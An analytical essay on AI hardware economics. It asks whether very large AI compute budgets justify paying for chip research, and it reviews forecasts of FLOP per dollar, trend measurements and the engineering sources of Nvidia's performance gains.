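# Does Spending on Chip Research Pay Off When AI Training Budgets Are Very Large?

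## The question and the argument for spending on research

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on chips they buy or rent. A developer with a fixed budget can spend all of it on chips, or spend some of it on research that makes chips faster or cheaper, so that each remaining dollar buys more arithmetic.

For most buyers, paying for chip research would not make sense. A better chip can cost billions of dollars to develop, whether the buyer wants a hundred or a million. But the savings grow with the size of the order while the research cost stays the same, so if chips can still improve, there should be some budget large enough for research to pay off. It is unclear whether AI budgets are heading toward that size, and what other obstacles there might be.

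### Computation and what a dollar buys

A training run is the computation that produces one AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour.

What connects computation to money is FLOP per dollar:

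total computation = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives some round numbers in the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. Nvidia's A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and ran at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1 bought 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and $10 million bought 3.6 × 10²⁴. These figures are close to those for PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts PaLM's training run at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson cites an estimate of about $10 million for its cost.

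Now suppose FLOP per dollar doubles. The same $10 million buys 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which used to cost $20 million. Doubling FLOP per dollar gives the buyer the same amount of computation as doubling the budget, and the whole case for research depends on that equivalence. It doesn't matter to the buyer how the doubling happens. As Lennart Heim notes in *Transformative AI and Compute*, hardware can offer more speed for the same price or the same speed for a lower price, and FLOP per dollar rises either way.

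A developer uses the same chips to train models, run experiments and serve users. Its computing budget is the money it spends on these uses in a given period. Cheaper computation helps with all of them, not just training.

### Who makes a chip

Few AI developers make chips, and no company makes one alone. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, which would otherwise be idle most of the time for lack of data. Equipment makers sell the factories their machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies the ones that print the finest patterns. Some very large buyers now design chips too, as Google did with its TPU, a custom chip for its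 own AI work.

All of these companies do hardware research, which here means research on everything from circuit design to manufacturing processes and the machines they use, but not the construction of factories. A developer who wants to pay for research therefore has to choose which companies to fund, and an advance at one company may be of little use until the others catch up. The supply of chips also depends on the whole chain, and Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the future output of AI chips by looking for bottlenecks along it.

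### From a trend in time to a trend that money can change

The argument came out of attempts to forecast AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to guess how much computation such a model would need, and also had to forecast the price of computation.

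According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected the price to halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. The forecast treats this decline as a trend over time. It also includes how much a developer is willing to spend on a training run, but that spending doesn't affect how good the chips are. A developer can buy more of today's chips or wait for better ones, but can't pay to get better ones sooner.

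Cotra based the trend on more than past data. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra sketched how FLOP per dollar could rise about 144-fold in twenty years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from designing chips around AI workloads, and three factors of 2 from falling costs. Some of those falling costs depend on progress slowing down, because a chipmaker can spread its research costs over more sales when a design stays current for longer. Part of the gain would therefore come from research having less to add, which makes it hard to credit research with all of it. Heim also reports that Cotra thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of the model.

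Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a different structure, borrowed from a standard model in growth economics in which progress depends on accumulated research. The research stock, S, is all hardware research spending to date, adjusted for inflation. Each time S doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles r times. Davidson estimated from historical data that r, the returns parameter, is about 5. In this model, FLOP per dollar would stop growing if research stopped and would grow faster if research surged.

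The two approaches agree closely about the recent past. Davidson assumed the research stock grew at about 5% a year. With r at 5, FLOP per dollar then grows at about 25% a year and doubles in a little under three years. Cotra's doubling time was two and a half years. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of Davidson's model with later data and finds that both forecasters were pretty close on FLOP per dollar and on willingness to spend. This is weak evidence that research spending drives the trend, because Cotra's model, in which FLOP per dollar rises with time rather than with research spending, did about as well. The two models' forecasts would diverge only if research spending departed from its past trend.

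The same look back found one bad miss. Davidson's formula has a third factor besides dollars and FLOP per dollar, the efficiency of the algorithms:

effective computation = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars

Both forecasters expected software to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200% a year. Doubling software efficiency is worth as much as doubling FLOP per dollar, so a developer can also spend research money on software, which has lately improved much faster than chips.

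### The trillion-dollar footnote

The argument for paying for chip research takes up two sentences in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson was estimating how fast hardware research could grow after what the report calls "wake up", the point at which governments, militaries and large technology companies grasp how much advanced AI could be worth. The central guess was growth of about 17% a year. In support of it Davidson remarks that demand for better chips will be huge once trillion-dollar training runs are a live possibility, and the footnote explains why. For someone about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run, it is worth spending $500 billion on research that doubles FLOP per dollar. The whole semiconductor industry, Davidson adds, was spending only $70 billion a year on research. (That figure covers chips of every sort. Davidson thought research aimed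 at AI chips came to perhaps a few billion.)

The $500 billion is what a buyer with a trillion-dollar bill should be willing to pay for a doubling of FLOP per dollar, not an estimate of what the doubling would cost. An estimate of the cost has to come from elsewhere, mainly from r. The $70 billion is also a yearly figure, so $500 billion is about seven years of the industry's research at that rate. It is unclear from the footnote whether the research money comes on top of the trillion or out of it. This matters because a buyer who takes $500 billion out of the trillion and doubles FLOP per dollar ends up with exactly as much computation as before.

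Davidson's forecast is much more cautious than the footnote. It has research spending growing 17% a year from $70 billion. At that rate, spending would take between eleven and twelve years to reach $500 billion a year. Davidson worried that this was too slow and thought it plausible that yearly spending would more than double in one quick jump. But Davidson was also unsure that the research sector could use that much money productively. The footnote is about how much a buyer would want better chips, which is a separate and easier question than how much the money could improve them.

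### What has to be true

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Some buyer's computing budget will be as large as the argument supposes, somewhere around a trillion dollars.
2. When that buyer comes along, FLOP per dollar can still double.
3. Research money causes the doubling, at a price the buyer can afford.
4. The better chips arrive in time for the buyer to use them.
5. The buyer who pays for the research keeps enough of the gain.

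If all five hold, a buyer who spends everything on chips is wasting money.

The trillion dollars is near the top of what either forecaster considered. Cotra capped the largest training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, roughly $200 billion. Davidson allowed it to reach about 1% of world GDP, the source of the trillion-dollar figure, but in most of Davidson's simulations AI could already do all cognitive work before any training run got that big. Taken literally, the footnote describes spending that usually doesn't happen in the model it comes from. I don't think this invalidates the premise, because a single training run is the wrong thing to count.

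Cheaper computation saves money on the whole computing budget for as long as the chips are in use. Several developers' budgets could add up to a trillion even if no single budget is that large.

Cotra's millionfold ceiling on chip improvement leaves room for about twenty doublings. The argument needs only one, but it must still be available after the progress made before the big buyer appears. Davidson's report makes r shrink towards zero as FLOP per dollar nears physical limits, but doesn't cover the engineering question of where those limits lie.

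The causal premise is harder to assess. FLOP per dollar has been doubling every few years without any AI developer paying half a trillion dollars for it, so the buyer can count only improvement that wouldn't have happened anyway. Davidson also deliberately simplified by crediting all past improvement to research. If some of it came from larger production runs and longer-lived designs, as in Cotra's sketch, then r is too high and a doubling costs more than the model implies.

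How soon research pays off depends on people as well as money. In a plainer account of the same work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that new researchers may need years before they can contribute at the cutting edge, especially in hardware. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles a year's progress, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists represent this with a crowding exponent, lambda. When lambda is below 1, doubling a year's spending less than doubles that year's progress. If AI spending rises to a trillion dollars within a few years, the large budgets that make the case for research strongest will arrive when there is the least time to do it.

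The last premise hardly comes up in Davidson's model, which has one worldwide total for research and one worldwide stock of chips, so the world gets the benefit of whatever research achieves. But if a single developer pays Nvidia or TSMC to improve a chip, its competitors may be able to buy the same chip, and the seller may raise the price until much of the saving is gone. Davidson explicitly set aside the possibility that heavy demand bids up the price of chips. So the argument could be right for the world as a whole, or for a government that cares about the whole industry, and still be wrong for every developer in it.

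## How FLOP per dollar is measured

To judge what extra research would add, a buyer has to know how fast FLOP per dollar is already rising. Published estimates for AI chips range from about 30% to about 50% a year. FLOP per dollar doubles in about 2.6 years at 30% and about 1.7 years at 50%. Most of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of chips, prices and kind of arithmetic.

### One chip, from price tag to computation

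Most trend estimates divide a chip's peak speed by its purchase price. One example is Nvidia's H100, the chip that got most of the money AI developers spent on chips in 2023 and 2024. *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, a guide from the vendor GMI Cloud, quotes its peak speed from Nvidia's datasheet as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Doubling the bits used for each number roughly halves the speed, so with 16-bit numbers the H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000, which gives 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

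A chip's total computation is its peak speed multiplied by how long it runs and the average fraction of peak speed it reaches. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it, so four years, or 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, is a reasonable life for a training chip. No chip runs at peak speed for that long, so we assume this one averages 40% of its peak. Total computation is proportional to that percentage, which makes it easy to recalculate for a different assumption.

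9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ s ≈ 5.0 × 10²² FLOP

5.0 × 10²² FLOP ÷ $26,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

But a chip also needs a server, a network, electricity and a building. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices a server of eight H200s at about $450,000. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Each chip's share is about $56,000 of the server's price and up to 1,275 watts of its power.

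For the network, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein in which switches take about 3% of a data center's budget and three other kinds of networking part take 2 to 3% each. That makes roughly a tenth altogether, though some of those parts come inside the server. Epoch AI estimates the whole budget at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $14 billion of it for things other than computing hardware, such as the building and its electrical equipment. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center, electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power bill, and the building costs its owner about 13% of its price each year. Applied to one chip over four years, these figures come to:

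| Cost added | Dollars per chip | Running total | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The H100 alone | 26,000 | 26,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rest of the server | 30,000 | 56,000 | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Network between servers | 6,000 | 62,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Electricity at full draw | 4,000 | 66,000 | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Four years' share of the building | 9,000 | 75,000 | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a very large buyer. In an earlier version of Epoch's model, which used H100 servers, the total cost was $10.8 million per megawatt per year. That is about $55,000 per chip over four years, or 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. With either estimate, the buyer gets less than half the FLOP per dollar calculated from the chip's price alone.

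Electricity is a small part of a data center's yearly cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a gigawatt data center at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Under the model's assumptions, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly cost. The lifetime of the computing equipment affects the yearly cost far more. That cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

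When these costs are counted, research that makes chips faster is worth more to the buyer than research that makes them cheaper to produce, even if both double speed per dollar of chip price. If Nvidia halved the H100's price, the total in the table would fall from $75,000 to $62,000, and the buyer would get 21% more computation per dollar. If Nvidia instead doubled the chip's speed without changing its price or power draw, the buyer would get 100% more.

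The extra costs have much less effect on the growth rate. Epoch finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so a dollar's worth of chips uses roughly as much power as before. As long as that continues, the trend in speed per dollar of chip price is a reasonable estimate of the trend in speed per dollar of full cost.

### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

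The most recent trend estimate comes from Epoch AI in August 2026. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. For each quarter, Epoch adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides by all the money spent:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Performance here is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. This is meant to put chips with different number formats on one scale, since a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. The H100 scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second, or 6.1 × 10¹¹ per dollar at its 2025 price. Epoch converts all prices to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the quarterly figures and takes the exponential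 growth rate from the slope.

The average rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which doubles the average every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

An exponential curve fits these three years poorly. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Then Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year. Epoch's quarterly figures show that Blackwell chips accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 20% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. The 49% figure therefore averages a period of slow growth with a single jump, and it could change a lot with a different start or end date. Epoch's interval accounts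 for scatter around the trend line, but twelve quarters with only one change of chip generation are not enough to estimate how often such jumps happen.

Not all of the growth came from better chips. The H100's performance per dollar rose from 0.80 to 1.00 on Epoch's relative scale over the three years, even though the chip hadn't changed. Its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and the rest of the rise came from adjusting for inflation. Because of export controls, Nvidia made a slower chip for China, the H20, which gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent about a tenth of their money on it in 2024. Without the H20, that year's average would have been about 8% higher.

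Epoch also makes a comparison over a longer period, between Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, and the GB300, the newest Nvidia chip in its data. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is again a gain of about 49% a year, but the match depends on a choice about number formats.

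### Longer histories

Epoch AI's 2022 study was long the standard reference. It combined two older datasets to cover 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the family that includes most AI chips) released between 2006 and 2021, and measured their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for notable machine learning models, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the small sample made this estimate less certain (1.54 to 3.13). Epoch suspected that this trend was faster partly because laboratories bought better chips as their budgets grew, and settled on about 2.5 years as the underlying rate.

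In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 Nvidia data center chips from 2007 to 2025. They fitted the same kind of exponential and found that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year while release prices grew 15%. Speed per dollar grew 41% a year with 16-bit numbers and 31% with 32-bit numbers. They didn't adjust prices for inflation. Adjusting for it would raise the 16-bit figure to around 44%, well inside Epoch's interval for recent purchases.

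| Estimate | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same chips, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

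Progress might be speeding up, but the table can't establish this because its rows differ in what they count as well as in date. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described performance per dollar as doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, with Blackwell continuing the pattern.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of number format probably distorts comparisons the most. Epoch's 2022 study cites three doubling times that Asya Bergal estimated in 2019, any of which a forecaster could have used: 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, 3.0 with 16-bit numbers, and 1.8 with 16-bit numbers when the chip could fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step.

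Nvidia's own estimate of its progress, known as Huang's law after its chief executive, is much higher. In the 2024 version, AI performance rises a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this figure compares the P100 at 16 bits with a Blackwell chip at 4 bits, and includes the newer chip's speedup from skipping zeros in the data. The shorter numbers account for a factor of about 4 and skipping zeros for a factor of 2, so the like-for-like gain is closer to 130-fold. That gain is in speed per chip, so it doesn't account for the newer chip's higher price.

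Even careful comparisons of FLOP per dollar can mix number formats. Epoch AI states that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 and does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Those figures fit the datasheets if the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the P100 uses 16-bit ones. If both use 16-bit numbers, the H100 does about nine times as much computation per dollar.

Multiplying by the number of bits, as Epoch did in August 2026, should fix this if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, but on the latest Nvidia chips it doesn't. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the processor in the GB300, at about 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so halving the bits roughly triples the speed. The GB300 has a 200-fold advantage over the P100 only at 4 bits. At 8 bits the advantage is about 120-fold, and the gain per dollar is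 about 21-fold instead of 37-fold. This also affects the trend, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Using the GB300's 8-bit score and leaving the rest of Epoch AI's quarterly data unchanged lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% a year to about 40%.

Both rates are correct. A developer whose training works with 4-bit numbers gets the larger gain, but cutting precision can't keep producing such gains indefinitely, because there are few bits left to remove.

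Estimates also depend on whether they describe the best chip, the typical chip or the average purchase. Epoch's 2022 study gave every model equal weight, including gaming cards that no AI developer would buy in bulk. When Epoch kept only the processor with the best performance per dollar in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found slower growth when they picked the fastest Nvidia chip in each year. Performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly for these chips than for the whole range, because their prices rose 23% a year.

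Weighting by spending comes closest to the FLOP per dollar that developers actually got. But the weighted average improves both when chips improve and when buyers move to better-value chips that were already on sale. It also lags behind the technology. The first Blackwell chips offered nearly twice the H100's performance per dollar as soon as they shipped, but the average took about a year to catch up while factories worked through the orders. The chips on offer are therefore a better guide to what research achieves, though the average purchase is better for estimating how much computation a budget buys this year.

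Chip prices are hard to establish because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its largest chips and big customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found no usable price for about a third of the chips they studied, so they left those out of the per-dollar analysis. Epoch's publications have used both $34,000 and $30,000 for the H100's early price, and the lower figure makes its performance per dollar 13% higher.

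A bigger problem is that prices don't all mean the same thing. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. In the last quarter of 2025 the figures were:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
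| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |
| All others | 2.42 | $9.0 billion |

Google's chip appears to deliver two and a half times as many FLOP per dollar as the GB300. Better engineering may explain some of the gap, but the comparison leaves out the margin Google would charge an outside buyer, and Epoch warns that it makes custom chips look better than they are.

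The price a developer pays for chips is the right one to use when it is deciding how to spend its budget. That price is a poor measure of what research has achieved, because it includes the chipmaker's margin, which changes for other reasons. If demand exceeds supply and Nvidia charges more, FLOP per dollar can stay flat even as the engineering improves. FLOP per dollar then jumps without any new research if competition later cuts the margin.

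All the trends above use peak speed, which chips rarely reach. Nvidia's figures assume a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. More importantly, slow memory limits the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, while memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8%. Workloads limited mostly by memory bandwidth have therefore gained far less per dollar over two decades than peak speed has.

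At least for serving users, though, recent evidence suggests that peak speed understated the value of the newest hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so they aren't trends per dollar. It's unclear whether training gained as much. Some benchmarks measure achieved speed, but the one that SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes tests how fast chips serve models. No such benchmark goes back to 2007, so long-term trends have to be based on datasheets.

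### Quality-adjusted prices

Economists faced these problems long before AI chips. Statistical agencies usually track a product's price by following the same model from one month to the next. This method is misleading for processors if the maker keeps old models at their original price and puts all the improvement into new ones. The agency then records flat prices, although buyers get more for their money each year. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that this had happened with Intel's processors in the 2000s. They instead estimated statistically how price depends on performance, and then calculated how the price of a given level of performance changed.

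*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites this work for a 42% yearly fall in Intel's prices up to 2013, alongside performance gains of 29% a year. It presents these as separate trends that both helped the buyer, but a quality-adjusted price already includes the performance gain, so the two rates shouldn't be combined. A 42% yearly fall by itself means that each dollar buys 72% more performance every year, which is faster than any of the AI chip trends above. Kenneth Flamm, one of the economists behind the 2026 Nvidia study, found a much sharper slowdown in processor prices after the early 2000s. So quality-adjusted estimates disagree even for ordinary processors, where the data are far better than for AI chips.

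The conversion between falling prices and rising performance is easy to get wrong. A price that falls by half is a doubling of what a dollar buys, so a 50% fall equals a 100% gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss work by Martin Baily and others in which the price of GPU computation falls about 24% a year, and describe the results as very different from their own. Taken at face value, though, a 24% fall is a 32% gain per dollar, almost exactly the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for 32-bit numbers. The real disagreement is about the parts. Baily's group has speed growing 23% a year and prices slightly falling, while the Nvidia study has both rising much faster. (Baily's two parts combined give only about a 24% gain, so the match may be partly luck.)

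A quality-adjusted index can in principle account for memory, power use and anything else buyers pay for. FLOP per dollar ignores all of these, which is a serious omission because Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Its advantage is that a developer can use it directly in the formula for total computation to work out how many operations a training run can have, which an index of chip quality doesn't allow.

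### The price of a benchmark score

Some estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper are much larger than these. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The longer report behind the article, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks and finds that the price has been falling about 47% per quarter.

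Most of the 13-fold yearly gain comes from something other than chips. Hardware improves by 49% a year, which accounts for about 0.6 of the 3.7 doublings in that gain. Dividing it out leaves a gain of almost ninefold a year. Better algorithms and smaller models that do the work of larger ones account for much of the remainder, but changes in what companies choose to charge may too. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr raised the opposite concern, that AI companies are selling at a loss and investors are paying for part of the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year, and also attributed it to a mixture of economic forces, hardware and algorithms.

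These are also prices for running a finished model, which can fall without training getting any cheaper. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Hardware that doubles its performance per dollar every two years would have cut that cost only to about $250. The remaining 50-fold reduction had to come from elsewhere, mostly better training methods, and chip research could not have supplied it.

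## Where the gains come from and how far they can go

AI chips got faster because engineers used fewer bits per number, built circuits for matrix multiplication, skipped calculations with zeros, shrank transistors and put more silicon in each package. Some of these steps can't be repeated, so past growth is a poor guide to what another doubling will take.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain, multiplied out

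The best public breakdown of the gains comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. He compared the K20X of 2012, which did 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which does 4,000 trillion, a 1,015-fold gain per chip. Dally credited a factor of 16 to smaller number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to finer manufacturing processes and 2 to skipping zeros. These factors multiply to 1,000. The thousandfold gain in Huang's law is for later chips and a shorter period.

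Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and arrived at 5,000-fold over twelve years. That talk has no figure for complex instructions, but the other factors multiply to 384, so the missing one must be about 13. Dividing the newer breakdown by the older one shows what changed between the H100 and Blackwell:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell | H100 to Blackwell |
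|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Complex instructions for matrices | 12.5 | about 13 | 1.04 |
| Finer manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two dies in one package | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |

A Blackwell chip is made of two dies (single pieces of silicon) joined together. This doubles the operations per chip but also doubles the silicon, so it does little to improve FLOP per dollar. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers added another factor of 2. Without those two factors, Blackwell performs only about 1.25 times as many operations as the H100.

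In Epoch AI's data, which adjust for number format, the first Blackwell chips delivered 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. If each die was only 1.25 times as fast, the rest of the gain came from buyers paying about 30% less per die. More research couldn't repeat that part of the gain, because a lower price isn't an engineering advance.

Dally's factors are rough. He explains most of them as savings in energy per operation, but chips also draw more power than they used to. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rated power of Nvidia's fastest chips rose 8.6% a year, or about 2.3-fold in a decade. That increase should account for part of the thousandfold gain, but Dally's factors already multiply to the full gain without it, so some of them must be too high.

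### What each source has left to give

Shorter numbers save energy mainly because multiplication works as it does on paper, with every digit of one number multiplied by every digit of the other. Halving the digits therefore cuts the work to a quarter, and going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it to a sixteenth. Dally's figures for an older process roughly match this, at 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 32-bit integers and 0.2 for two 8-bit ones.

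Going from 8 bits to 4 added only a factor of 2. One likely reason is that multiplication no longer uses most of the energy. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic took 47% of the energy and moving data took most of the rest. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length.

A 4-bit number is already coarse, with just 15 possible values according to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. To make such numbers usable, Nvidia's format gives every group of 16 a shared scale factor, which raises the storage per number to about 4.5 bits. With 2-bit numbers, the same scale factor would take up a fifth of the storage. Dally expects formats well below 4 bits to work but says the easy gains are gone. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. Even if Dally is right, the length can be halved only twice more, from 4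 bits to 1.

Further gains from complex instructions are more limited. Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the inputs, which takes about 30 picojoules by Dally's figures. A simple instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so 95% of the energy goes to overhead. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, with the same 30-picojoule overhead. This cuts the energy per operation roughly 14-fold, from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. In the 2026 talk, Dally put the remaining overhead at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

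Skipping zeros gives a factor of 2 because Nvidia's chips require a fixed pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. Dally and a colleague showed about a decade ago that many networks still work after losing most of their connections, which suggests there is more to gain. But zeros in irregular places are hard for hardware to exploit, and Dally describes several failed attempts. Also, only developers whose models tolerate the fixed pattern can get the factor of 2.

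Individual dies can't get much bigger either. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that lithography machines can print at once. Manufacturers can get around that limit by joining dies, but the buyer has to pay for each one.

Designers can also remove circuits that AI doesn't need. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia removed many of the 64-bit circuits from the B300 and used the space for circuits that process shorter numbers, which raised its 4-bit speed by more than 50% over the B200. The change made the chip worse for scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia can't repeat this gain once the 64-bit circuits are gone.

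Finer processes are the one source of gains that chipmakers have renewed every few years, and they contributed surprisingly little. Moving from 28 to 4 nanometres brought much less than the sevenfold improvement the names suggest. Dally says that the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold, and that performance per watt improved about threefold. Over twelve years, that threefold gain is less than 10% a year. Performance per watt may understate what finer processes contributed, because wires three times closer together in both directions leave room for up to nine times as many circuits. Without that room, Nvidia couldn't have fitted so many matrix circuits on a die.

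### Memory and links between chips

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. The H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes per second from memory, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers, and it can do about 580 operations in the time it takes to read one number. To reach its peak speed, it must use each number hundreds of times before replacing it.

During training, a chip can usually do many calculations with each model weight it reads, because it processes many pieces of text at once with the same weights. When generating text, a model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read all its active weights for each one. With a single user, each weight read is used for only one multiplication and one addition, which limits an H100 to about 0.3% of its peak speed. Companies serve many users together to get more use out of each read, but each user then waits longer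 for an answer.

Memory is improving more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over a decade, that is about a 127-fold gain in speed and less than an 8-fold gain in bandwidth. The bandwidth of stacked memory, which Nvidia adopted in 2016, has grown about 27% a year, compared with 13% for older kinds, but still far more slowly than arithmetic speed.

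Shorter number formats have partly made up for memory bandwidth growing more slowly than arithmetic speed, since a 4-bit number takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one. That source of improvement ends when formats stop shrinking. Nvidia's B300 does arithmetic faster than the B200 and has more memory, but its memory bandwidth is the same, 8 terabytes per second, so a job that spends all its time reading from memory runs no faster on it.

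The links between chips matter because large models don't fit on one chip. The speed of Nvidia's fast links doubled from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 1,800 on Blackwell, while peak operations per chip rose fivefold by Dally's count. One change of generation is too little to establish a trend. Connections between servers are slower. An eight-chip H100 server has one network port per chip, and each port carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

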